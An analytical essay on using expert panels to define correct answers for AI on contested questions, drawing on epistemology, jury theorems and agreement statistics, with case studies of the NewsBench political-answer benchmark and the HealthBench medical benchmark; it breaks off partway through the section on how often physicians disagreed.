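# Expert panels as the standard of correct answers for AI on contested questions

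## What it means to let an expert panel define the correct answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of their behaviour from judgements about which answers are good. A developer can check arithmetic or computer code mechanically, but somebody has to judge whether a reply to someone in distress was wise, or whether an account of a border dispute was fair. Some developers ask an expert panel, a small group that they choose for its credentials or reputation. The panel's collective judgement then serves as the ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when anyone scores a model, and as the alignment target, the standard that developers train or grade a model's behaviour to match.

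Letting an expert panel define the correct answer causes little trouble where experts agree and can show why. It is harder to defend on contested questions, where informed people disagree because the evidence is incomplete, their values differ, or both. On these questions, the choice of panel can determine the answer. Whether the panel is likely to be right then needs to be considered separately from what would entitle it to decide for everyone else.

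### How a panel's judgement reaches a model

The most direct way for experts to define the correct answer is to mark each of a model's answers as acceptable or not, or to write the ideal answer themselves. The developer then trains the model towards what they approved. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes such work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal responses to messages about mental health, and others rated responses from different models. In one exercise, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39–52% fewer undesired ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

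Experts rarely give identical labels, so the developer also needs a way to combine them. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a common method in which the developer keeps the most frequent label as the "gold" label and discards the others. A panel of nine that splits five to four then produces the same training example as a unanimous panel.

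A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, for grading answers. Once experts have written or reviewed the criteria, a person or program can apply them to any number of answers that the experts never saw. In training, the points can serve as the reward that the model learns to maximise. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, uses rubrics from physicians. For conversations about distress, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour and had outside clinicians review its definitions and policies. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, OpenAI's automated grading scored the new GPT-5 at 92% compliance with the guides and the previous version at 27%. Such a score measures how closely answers follow a document, so a model can gain points by repeating the document's mistakes.

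Developers can also fit an AI judge to the panel, using a language model to grade other models' answers in place of human graders. They collect the panel's verdicts on a sample of answers, adjust the judge until it reproduces those verdicts on answers held back for testing, and then let it grade far more answers than a human panel could. Forum AI, the company behind NewsBench, a benchmark for answers about news and politics, uses judges that its experts have trained. Its paper *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* presents the panel's verdicts as material for improving models as well as for testing them. Imperfect copying can make the judge less accurate than the panel. If a panel is right on 80% of yes-or-no items and the judge matches the panel on 90%, with mismatches unrelated to the panel's mistakes, the judge is right on 74%.

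In the loosest arrangement, a company drafts rules for how its models should behave, experts comment on them, and the company decides. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a council of specialists in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction that advises on product, research and policy decisions, while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* repeats this point. The company is clearly responsible for the decision and can overrule its advisers. With labels and fitted judges, the company's role is easier to overlook because it consists of choosing who sits on the panel and how to count the votes.

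### Facts, values and mixtures of the two

Some contested questions have a factual answer that nobody knows yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of the average global surface temperature in 2100. It will eventually be measured, and climate scientists can estimate it better than other people. They could still all be wrong, since the evidence available now may not determine the answer even for someone who interprets it perfectly.

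People can agree on every fact and still disagree about a moral or political question. Two people may, for example, accept the same account of how a farm raises and kills its animals but disagree about whether it is wrong to eat them. Philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers and, if they do, what makes those answers correct.

Many public questions combine facts and value judgments. Whether a parliament should give the health system more money depends on both what the money would do for patients and how much that gain matters compared with better schools or lower taxes. Health economists study the first question, but they do not study the second in the same sense. A panel of them would probably have a view on the whole question. The risk is that people would trust its judgment about priorities because of its expertise on the effects of spending, without noticing the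 difference.

The same distinction affects what a developer should do with disagreement. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale. Counting how often a name occurs in a document is at one end, where one answer is true and a dissenting label is an error to remove. Identifying sexist or political language is at the other, where people draw on their own experience and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll think disagreement on such tasks is information, and that there is no single correct label. They conclude that where end users need to agree with a model's decisions, the labels should represent those users. Forum AI argues nearly the reverse, that the typical rater lacks the background to tell whether an answer on the Iranian nuclear negotiations gives the strongest version of each side's case. Both can be right on a mixed question. Knowing the negotiating positions takes expertise, but that does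 not mean the experts' sense of which position is reasonable should count for more than anyone else's.

### Why defer to experts, and to which ones

The general case for deference is strong. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with ordinary beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, for which most believers have no evidence of their own. They do have good reason to believe that somebody else has good reason to believe it. Hardwig argues that this is enough to make the belief rational, even if the layperson has not done the research, could never learn to do it, and would not understand the results. If it were not enough, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, because each person could check a smaller share of it. Researchers depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many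 of whom could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is any good, so the layperson may have to accept that it fails even while it still looks convincing. Hardwig does allow a layperson to reject an expert's view because of facts about the expert. The expert may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be unwilling to admit an error because doing so would damage a claim to special competence. Experts also sometimes cover for colleagues or give way to pressure from their field.

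Hardwig's argument gives less support to panels on contested questions than it first appears to. He limits it to propositions for which there is evidence, which excludes the part of a dispute that depends on values. He also grants that when experts are divided, the layperson has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or decide on some admittedly nonrational basis. Experts are very often divided on contested questions. A majority vote of nine experts hides this problem without solving it, because someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the rest of the field is equally split. A developer who took Hardwig's concession seriously might instead train the model to report the division.

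According to Hardwig, experts are less likely than laypeople to be mistaken wherever sustained inquiry is an effective way to settle the question. But Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites empirical evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts are subject to much the same cognitive biases. Because this evidence concerns judgement under uncertainty, it applies to forecasts and judgement calls, which are a large part of what a developer wants from a panel, but not to an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse.

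Somebody also has to choose the experts, and that person is usually a layperson in the subject. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could be justified in trusting one expert over another when the two disagree. An AI company assembling a panel on monetary policy faces the same problem. Goldman examines five kinds of evidence a novice might use.

A novice can listen to the experts argue. The novice won't be able to check much of what they say, but may notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman regards this as a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can have them without knowing the subject.

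A novice could also count the other experts on each side. Goldman objects that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, even a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Once one expert has asserted a claim, a second expert's agreement adds weight only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, the assertion of an expert who is right 70% of the time raises the novice's confidence to 70%. Agreement from a second expert of the same quality, reasoning independently, raises it to about 84%. Agreement from a colleague who repeats the first expert four times out of five, whether or not the claim is true, leaves it at 70%. The same problem can arise without outright copying, because people in one field commonly take their views from the same few authorities.

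Credentials and ratings are assessments by other experts. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because a degree shows that established members of a field were satisfied with the candidate's grasp of the methods and propositions they consider fundamental. The degree does not show whether these are sound. Goldman cites a 1994 critique by Robyn Dawes, which questioned whether mental health professionals have real expertise, even though the profession relies heavily on credentials.

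Evidence of experts' interests and biases is often easier for an outsider to obtain. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Comparing biases helps a novice only when one side is less biased than the other. If a whole discipline shares a bias, perhaps because people with certain viewpoints never entered it or because everyone's funding depends on the same claims, the novice has no unbiased rival to consult.

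Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Novices can use it because they can eventually check some answers that only specialists could give in advance. Only a specialist can say today whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. People who are repeatedly right in advance show their expertise even to those who cannot follow their methods, and they can then vouch for others or train them. But novices can rarely get these records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right.

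Experts often have no track record on contested questions. A forecast for 2100 can't be checked in time to help, and no future event will show laypeople whether eating meat is wrong. A developer could instead test candidates on related factual questions that have since been resolved. Forum AI's four principles for choosing experts are dispassionate reasoning, a high public profile, better judgement than current AI systems on the hardest questions, and a mixture of professional backgrounds. None of them requires a record of correct answers, although such a record could test the claim to better judgement. Forum AI argues that well-known people are harder to pressure because their reputations are at stake. Prominence plausibly protects against bribery or quiet compromise, but it also gives experts more to lose by admitting a mistake, which is one of Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer.

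### What a majority adds

A panel can be more likely to be right than any single expert, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

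The majority of a nine-member panel is right when at least five members are right. If each member is right 70% of the time, exactly five are right about 17% of the time, because there are 126 ways to choose the five and each has probability 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴. Adding the probabilities for six, seven, eight and nine shows that the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and the developer would do better to pick one member at random.

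Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee it, because people who never influence one another can still share causes of error, such as the same evidence, concepts and methods, or even the same noisy room. Experts from one discipline share many of these. Suppose that half the time all nine experts follow one shared source, which is right 70% of the time. In those cases their nine votes are no more reliable than one, and the panel is right 70% of the time, compared with 90% when its members judge independently. Its overall reliability is the average of the two, about 80%.

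| Each member (and the shared source) is right | Majority of nine, all independent | Majority of nine, all following one source half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 67% |
| 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 98% | 89% |

Testing the members one at a time would not expose the problem, since each is right equally often in both cases. A larger panel would not fix it either. If members are right 70% of the time and rely on a shared source half the time, the majority will not be right more than 85% of the time, however many members are added. In more realistic versions of the theorem, too, a very large group does about as well as its common evidence allows, and if that evidence is misleading, additional votes only confirm the error. Discussion pools what the members know, which usually makes each of them more reliable, but it also makes their judgements more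 alike and can spread one member's mistake to the rest.

The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote. If a developer defines the correct answer as whatever the panel decides, the panel cannot be wrong, and Condorcet's reasoning does not support it. The assumption is safe for a question about the temperature in 2100 but disputed for moral questions. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem does not require moral facts in a strong sense. A standard that a society shared before the vote would be enough. The panel would then be estimating what its society holds, and being a professor may not help much with that.

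All of this concerns epistemic authority, being more likely than others to be correct about a subject. Political legitimacy, the right to settle a matter for people who disagree, needs a separate justification, because being correct does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. A panel of excellent forecasters could have epistemic authority over the effects of a tax but no legitimacy to impose one.

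### Measuring agreement

Developers rarely know how often their experts are right, so they commonly report how often the experts agree. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two graders, or two panels, give the same verdict. OpenAI found rates of 71–77% among the clinicians who judged whether its models' responses were desirable.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret alone, because two people who graded at random would agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the standard formula, which is due to the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

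κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Suppose two graders read the same 200 answers and each fails 40 of them, or 20%. They give the same verdict on 170, so their agreement rate is 85%. If each had failed 20% at random, both would have passed an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have failed it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved, which here is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. They agreed less about which answers to fail than the 85% suggests, since both failed only 25 of the 55 answers that at least one of them failed.

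The correction for chance agreement is larger when one verdict is rare. Two graders who each fail 5% of answers would agree on 90.5% by chance, so an agreement rate of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.05. A rate of 74%, in the middle of OpenAI's range, would give a kappa of 0.48 if the clinicians failed half the responses and 0.19 if they failed a fifth. Not all statisticians accept this way of estimating chance agreement, and Moons and Vandervieren review cases in which it gives odd results. Kappa is still more informative than the raw percentage, and Kraus and Kroll advise against relying on percentages alone.

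Neither measure shows that the graders are right. Goldman's guru and followers would score a kappa of 1. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who wanted to classify television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

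## NewsBench: public figures as the standard for political answers

NewsBench tests how chatbots answer questions about politics and current events. Forum AI published the first results in May 2026. Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor and head of news at Meta, had launched the company seven months earlier with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI safety at Meta. The benchmark's standard for a good answer comes from prominent people in government, intelligence, economics and journalism.

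Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company's network has more than 500 experts. It names the Democratic former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, the Republican former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy, the historian Niall Ferguson, the CNN anchor Fareed Zakaria and the journalist Salena Zito. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* adds the commentator Scott Jennings, the physician Jordan Shlain, the former Colombian president Iván Duque Márquez and the former Serbian foreign minister Vuk Jeremić. HumanX's conference page *Campbell Brown* also lists the former Secretary of State Antony Blinken and the former White House cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger.

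Forum AI wants experts from both parties, and its four principles for choosing them do not require them to be nonpartisan. It considers an exact balance between the parties less important than an expert's ability to state the other side's case fairly. Candidates work through practice cases before they join. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), these cases test how carefully candidates reason, not whether their answers match the company's.

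### From interviews to AI judges

Forum AI begins by interviewing senior experts at length. It shows them real chatbot answers and asks what they notice, what they would compare each answer with, and what would change their verdict. A small group of the company's own experts then turns the transcripts into draft standards.

The neutrality standards are a flowchart in which every path ends in a pass or a fail. The grader first decides what kind of prompt the user wrote, then applies the rule for that kind. If the user asks for the case for one side, the model passes if it makes that case and fails if it refuses. On a question about what the government should do, the model must present the positions without steering the reader. If a question contains a false premise, the model must correct it without overcorrecting.

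Specialists with lower public profiles, such as think-tank economists and investigative journalists, test the draft by independently using it to grade answers. Where they disagree, Forum AI looks for unclear wording and revises the standards. The revisions make grading more consistent. In the benchmark's white paper, *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa on which 0 is again chance level and 1 is perfect. Alpha for classifying the type of source an answer cites rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after revision.

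The specialists next label a fresh set of answers, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. Goldfarb and colleagues recognise that some disagreements come from deep differences between reasonable people, and they send these to a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it cannot agree. The company then rewrites its AI judges' instructions to bring their verdicts closer to these labels. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* adds a last step, in which the hardest calls go to a panel of distinguished experts and to the company's leadership.

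The senior experts shape the rules and settle disputes, while the specialists do most of the grading. The white paper reports how well the specialists agreed with one another, but it does not give the panel's size, its members' names or a record of dissents. It also gives no measure of agreement among the senior experts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether McCarthy and Summers disagreed about what neutrality requires.

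### The May 2026 results

Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and graded 12,542 responses. The table gives the white paper's figures for each model. The fourth column compares left-leaning with right-leaning answers, counting only answers that failed on neutrality and had a clear direction.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Answers failing on neutrality | Direction of partisan failures | Average source score (out of 100) |
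|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 25.2% | Left 15.5 times as often | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 17.0% | Left 4.9 times as often | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.8% | Left 12.7 times as often | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 29.9% | Right 4.2 times as often | 73.7 |

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* also reports that about 15% of all responses cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet. On foreign policy, the share was 35% overall, 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. More than 45% of responses cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank. Grok did so in 74% of its answers and ChatGPT in 56%.

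The headline figure was a 90% chance that an answer about the coming midterm elections had a material flaw, which Forum AI defined as at least one of a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a state-controlled outlet. Across all topics, those faults occurred in about 30%, 22% and 15% of answers respectively, so at most 67% of answers had any of them. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* gives the factual error rate for election answers as nearly 36%. Election answers must therefore have been much worse than average on neutrality or sources, or the 90% must include other faults.

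The same article quotes an Anthropic spokesperson: "We'd welcome the opportunity to review the underlying data behind this report". The other three developers did not comment. Forum AI keeps its test prompts private so that developers cannot train on them, which is a common and sensible precaution. It also treats the full neutrality flowcharts as proprietary. But a developer that wants to dispute a failing grade needs to see the answer and the rule it broke.

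The accuracy ranking has some outside support. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots, which the consultancy Dewey Square Group carried out for a nonprofit. On voting questions in October 2026, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, although OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings. The outside support matters because Forum AI's fact-checking judge runs partly on GPT-5.5, the model that came first, and might favour that model's answers.

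The size of the gaps depends on how Forum AI counts. An answer fails on accuracy if any one of its claims is false, so longer answers have more chances to fail. Grok averaged 19 checkable claims per answer and Gemini 11. The error rates per claim were 4.3% for Claude, 3.6% for Grok, 3.1% for Gemini and 0.9% for ChatGPT. These rates are easier to reconcile with the results of another study. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Ho, Jurafsky and Zou, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 factual questions based on the same day's BBC reporting, and the best systems answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

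A chatbot can cite a state outlet without repeating propaganda. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and were better than search engines at not repeating them uncritically.

### What 86% agreement shows

Forum AI says it adjusted its judges until they reached 86% agreement with the experts' consensus. It does not say which task this figure describes, but it matches the white paper's result for neutrality. On the same measure, the judges matched the experts on 97% of verdicts about state control, 79% about source type, 78% about political lean and 74% about factual claims.

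If the 86% refers to neutrality, and the experts failed roughly 22% of answers, as the judge did in the main evaluation, a judge that passed every answer would agree with the experts about 78% of the time. The fitted judge would be only eight points better, with a kappa of about 0.59.

The assumption about the experts' failure rate is probably wrong, in a way that favours Forum AI. Goldfarb and colleagues sent every test answer that failed on neutrality to a further test of political lean. The neutrality test had 159 answers and the lean test had 99, so the experts seem to have failed about 62%. The researchers had deliberately included more of the rarer verdicts. With this mixture, a judge that passed every answer would agree with the experts 38% of the time, and one that failed every answer would agree 62% of the time. The judge's kappa is then about 0.70, close to the alpha of 0.72 between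 the human specialists. By that measure, the judge agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as one specialist agrees with another.

A judge this accurate can still greatly overstate how often chatbots fail. Suppose it misgrades 15% of the answers that deserve to pass and 15% of those that deserve to fail, and the experts would fail 100 out of 1,000 ordinary answers. The judge would correctly fail 85 of those 100 and wrongly fail 135 of the other 900, for a total of 220, or 22%. That is almost exactly the average failure rate that NewsBench reports for its four models, so the published rate could be more than double what the experts would have found. The judge may make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers, which probably include fewer borderline cases than the test did. Having experts grade a random sample of the 12,542 responses would show whether the published rate is too high.

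The specialists agreed least about facts. Their alpha on whether a claim was true was 0.39, well below the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues set. Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly people read a claim. For example, the specialists disagreed about whether "most states" openly say that the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. The judge matched the experts 74% of the time. A judge that accepted every claim would have matched them about 80% of the time, because the researchers built the test so that 20% of the claims were unsupported. The real judge is still more useful, since it caught roughly three-quarters of the false claims, but it also rejected about a quarter of the claims that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that 60% were either correct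 or involved real ambiguity, so the experts had made some of the mistakes.

The source scores are weaker evidence than they look. For whole answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was only 0.37, and the average difference was 12.8 points, while the best and worst chatbots are less than eight points apart. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but a consistent error about one kind of source would not. It would affect some chatbots' scores more than others', because the chatbots favour different kinds of sources.

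Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their source judge with two that AI coding agents had designed without expert guidance and without seeing the experts' labels or categories. The expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 against the experts' labels for spotting bad sources, and the other two had 0.30 and 0.03. They take this as evidence that capable models cannot replace expert judgement. But the comparison shows that a model cannot guess the panel's rules, which would be equally true if the rules were bad.

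Some of the rules are answers to contested questions. The white paper lists Al Jazeera, which the government of Qatar funds, with Russia's RT and China's Xinhua as examples of state-controlled outlets. It exempts the BBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle as state-funded but editorially independent. People who follow the news closely disagree about where Al Jazeera belongs, but graders who follow the guidelines will agree because they are given the classification. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that their neutrality rules are debatable too, and Goldfarb and colleagues leave open whether an equally qualified second panel would set different labels.

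### Fame and good judgement

Forum AI bases its case for the panel on who its members are, arguing that their public reputations protect their independence and that they reason better than current AI systems about complex political issues.

The best-known evidence on political experts is in psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Those who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. The experts whom the media consulted most were less accurate and more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock's explanation was that the media prefer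 people who tell a simple story with confidence, and that such people tend to forecast poorly.

This evidence counts against choosing judges by their fame. It is less relevant to whether fame protects judges from pressure, because Tetlock promised the experts anonymity, so their public reputations were not at stake in the study. Grading an answer is also a different task from predicting an election, and someone who forecasts badly may still know whether a summary of the Iran nuclear talks leaves out Tehran's main argument.

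Reputation gives experts a reason to judge carefully and fairly only if people know which judgments are theirs. Forum AI says that its pool contains no anonymous raters and that its experts' names are on the line. Yet the white paper identifies the specialists only by occupation and attributes no label to a named person, so a well-known expert who made a careless or partisan call on a NewsBench answer would not lose any public reputation.

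Goldfarb and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that expertise tends to fail in long-range political prediction. They respond with his later work on "superforecasters", which found that structured methods and regular feedback greatly improve judgement. Forum AI's flowcharts supply structure, but its entry exercises do not select people for accuracy, whereas researchers identified superforecasters by scoring their predictions.

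Forecasting contests offer a partial test of whether experts reason better than AI. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* covers FutureEval, in which teams of professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. The professionals won all four quarterly comparisons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, three of them by statistically significant margins. Their lead was larger in the last comparison than in the first. These results support Forum AI's claim as of mid-2025, but AI systems have improved a great deal since. They also do not show that former Cabinet secretaries would have won, because the winners were professional forecasters.

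Forum AI could test its panel by having the experts answer the same ForecastBench questions as the leading models. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench as a continuing contest that draws new questions from prediction markets and public databases and scores AI forecasts once the answers are known. The results would show whether the experts or the models judge uncertain political events better, but not which are better at recognising a neutral answer, because no later event reveals that.

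### Asking the public instead

The people who read the answers could also judge whether they are neutral. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes such a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 people in the United States to rate the slant of the responses. The questions covered topics such as the death penalty, school vouchers and transgender rights.

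On 18 of the 30 questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, whose average rating was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased, rated them as higher in quality and were more inclined to trust them.

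Hall later co-wrote both Forum AI papers, which reject public opinion as a standard. Wilde and colleagues object that nobody has validated polls or untrained raters as measures of news answer quality. Their objection is surely right for questions of fact, and Hall had already acknowledged that an answer can seem neutral to users but be wrong, or seem biased but be correct.

The objection is weaker for neutrality. People call an answer neutral at least partly because both Republicans and Democrats feel it treats them fairly. A survey measures this directly, while a panel of former officials has to guess. A survey can also report each party's ratings separately, whereas NewsBench gives one verdict. But popular views can be unfair to a small minority, or to a position that few people have heard of. Hall also warns that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo.

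### How the prompt changes the score

In June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported a *Washington Post* test that counted how often models gave arguments from only one side. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but its one-sided answers still leaned left more often than right. NewsBench had found the reverse for Grok 4.3, with four times as many failures on the right as on the left.

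The *Post* had told the models to answer at a ninth-grade reading level and in no more than 30 words, which makes it hard to give two sides of an argument. A critic reran the test on two models, first with the same instructions and then without some or all of them. The critic also removed questions where one of the supposed party positions had little support within that party, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

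| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

None of the deleted instructions mentioned politics. The result also depended on how bias was defined. When the critic had AI judges assess each answer's overall political position, instead of whether it gave both sides, 67% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions were still left of centre. A developer could truthfully report 80%, 67% or 16% for the same model.

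NewsBench has no 30-word limit and lets models search the web, but its prompts still affect the result. Just under half come from real users, and the rest are synthetic or written by experts, partly to provoke known failures. This mix is good for finding weaknesses but a poor basis for the 90% figure, which is presented to the public as the likelihood that an ordinary question gets a flawed answer.

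### Federal demand for a neutrality test

Scores like these now matter to companies that sell AI to the US government. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the models that agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Hall explains that a December 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget turned the order into two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and Hall describes them as scrambling to evaluate models without an established method for doing so.

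Hall argues that the government should set general rules but should not judge individual AI answers, because judging them would lead towards state control of information. Developers cannot credibly grade themselves either, so there is a role for independent evaluators. HumanX's page describes Forum AI as helping AI labs and government contractors meet the new requirements on bias and neutrality. If agencies accepted its scores as evidence of compliance, developers would have a strong reason to train their models towards the panel's idea of neutrality. By choosing the experts, a private company would then help decide what counts as neutral for the government and for many other users of the same models, without a public appointment process or a way to appeal.

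Forum AI's independence also has limits. Axios reports that it charges AI companies a monthly fee for evaluations and sells them training data, and that the venture fund of the AI search company Perplexity has invested in it. Some experts are paid and others hold shares. Forum AI also offers original content from its experts to fill the gaps it finds in several models' answers, so it earns money from both finding faults and helping to fix them.

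## HealthBench: physicians as the standard for health answers

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. Arora and colleagues built it in 2025 with 262 physicians, who wrote the criteria for good answers. Unlike Forum AI, OpenAI published its criteria and tens of thousands of the doctors' verdicts, so outsiders can study how much the doctors agreed and how reliable a guide their agreement is to the right answer. Medicine should also suit an expert panel, because doctors train for years and trials can eventually show whether much of their advice was right.

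### From 262 doctors to a score

The physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, a language model generated most of the conversations from the physicians' ideas, and physicians then wrote a rubric for each one. Each of the 5,000 conversations ends with a user's message for the model being tested to answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026) introduces a Chinese counterpart and compares its design with HealthBench's. HealthBench's rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

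Each criterion carries up to 10 points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for an error or a danger. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation, discusses a conversation in Brazilian Portuguese about acute chest pain. One criterion gives an answer 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance on a Brazilian emergency number.

An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. If the positive criteria add up to 50 points, an answer that earns 35 of them and makes one error worth −8 scores 27 out of 50, or 54%. A model's overall score is its average across the conversations.

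An answer that never mentions an ambulance can therefore make up the 9 points by meeting several criteria worth fewer points. ClinConsensus uses a threshold instead, so that strength on some criteria cannot simply offset gaps in others. The points also involve value judgements, because a study could show that calling an ambulance saves lives but could not settle whether it deserves 9 points and a clear explanation 4.

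Only a small part of HealthBench records a collective judgement. Several physicians validated 34 consensus criteria on matters such as emergency referral. These criteria cover 3,671 of the conversations. Each of the other criteria applies to a single conversation, and nobody made them consistent. The physicians who prepared JHealthBench-L found a rubric that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication, and another that deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that a good answer should give. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics, not from translation or national differences.

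*ClinAlign* (2026) uses rubrics to train models. Clinicians corrected AI-drafted rubrics for 7,034 examples, and the researchers condensed the results into 119 general principles. They used these principles to write rubrics for new questions and trained a model with those rubrics.

### How often the doctors disagreed

To check the AI judge, OpenAI had physicians apply the consensus criteria to answers from language models. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 resulting judgements from 186 of the 262 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. The median case had two graders, and graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

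The doctors marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. At that rate, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so their actual agreement of roughly 78% gives a kappa of only about 0.38. A kappa this low is not unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28.

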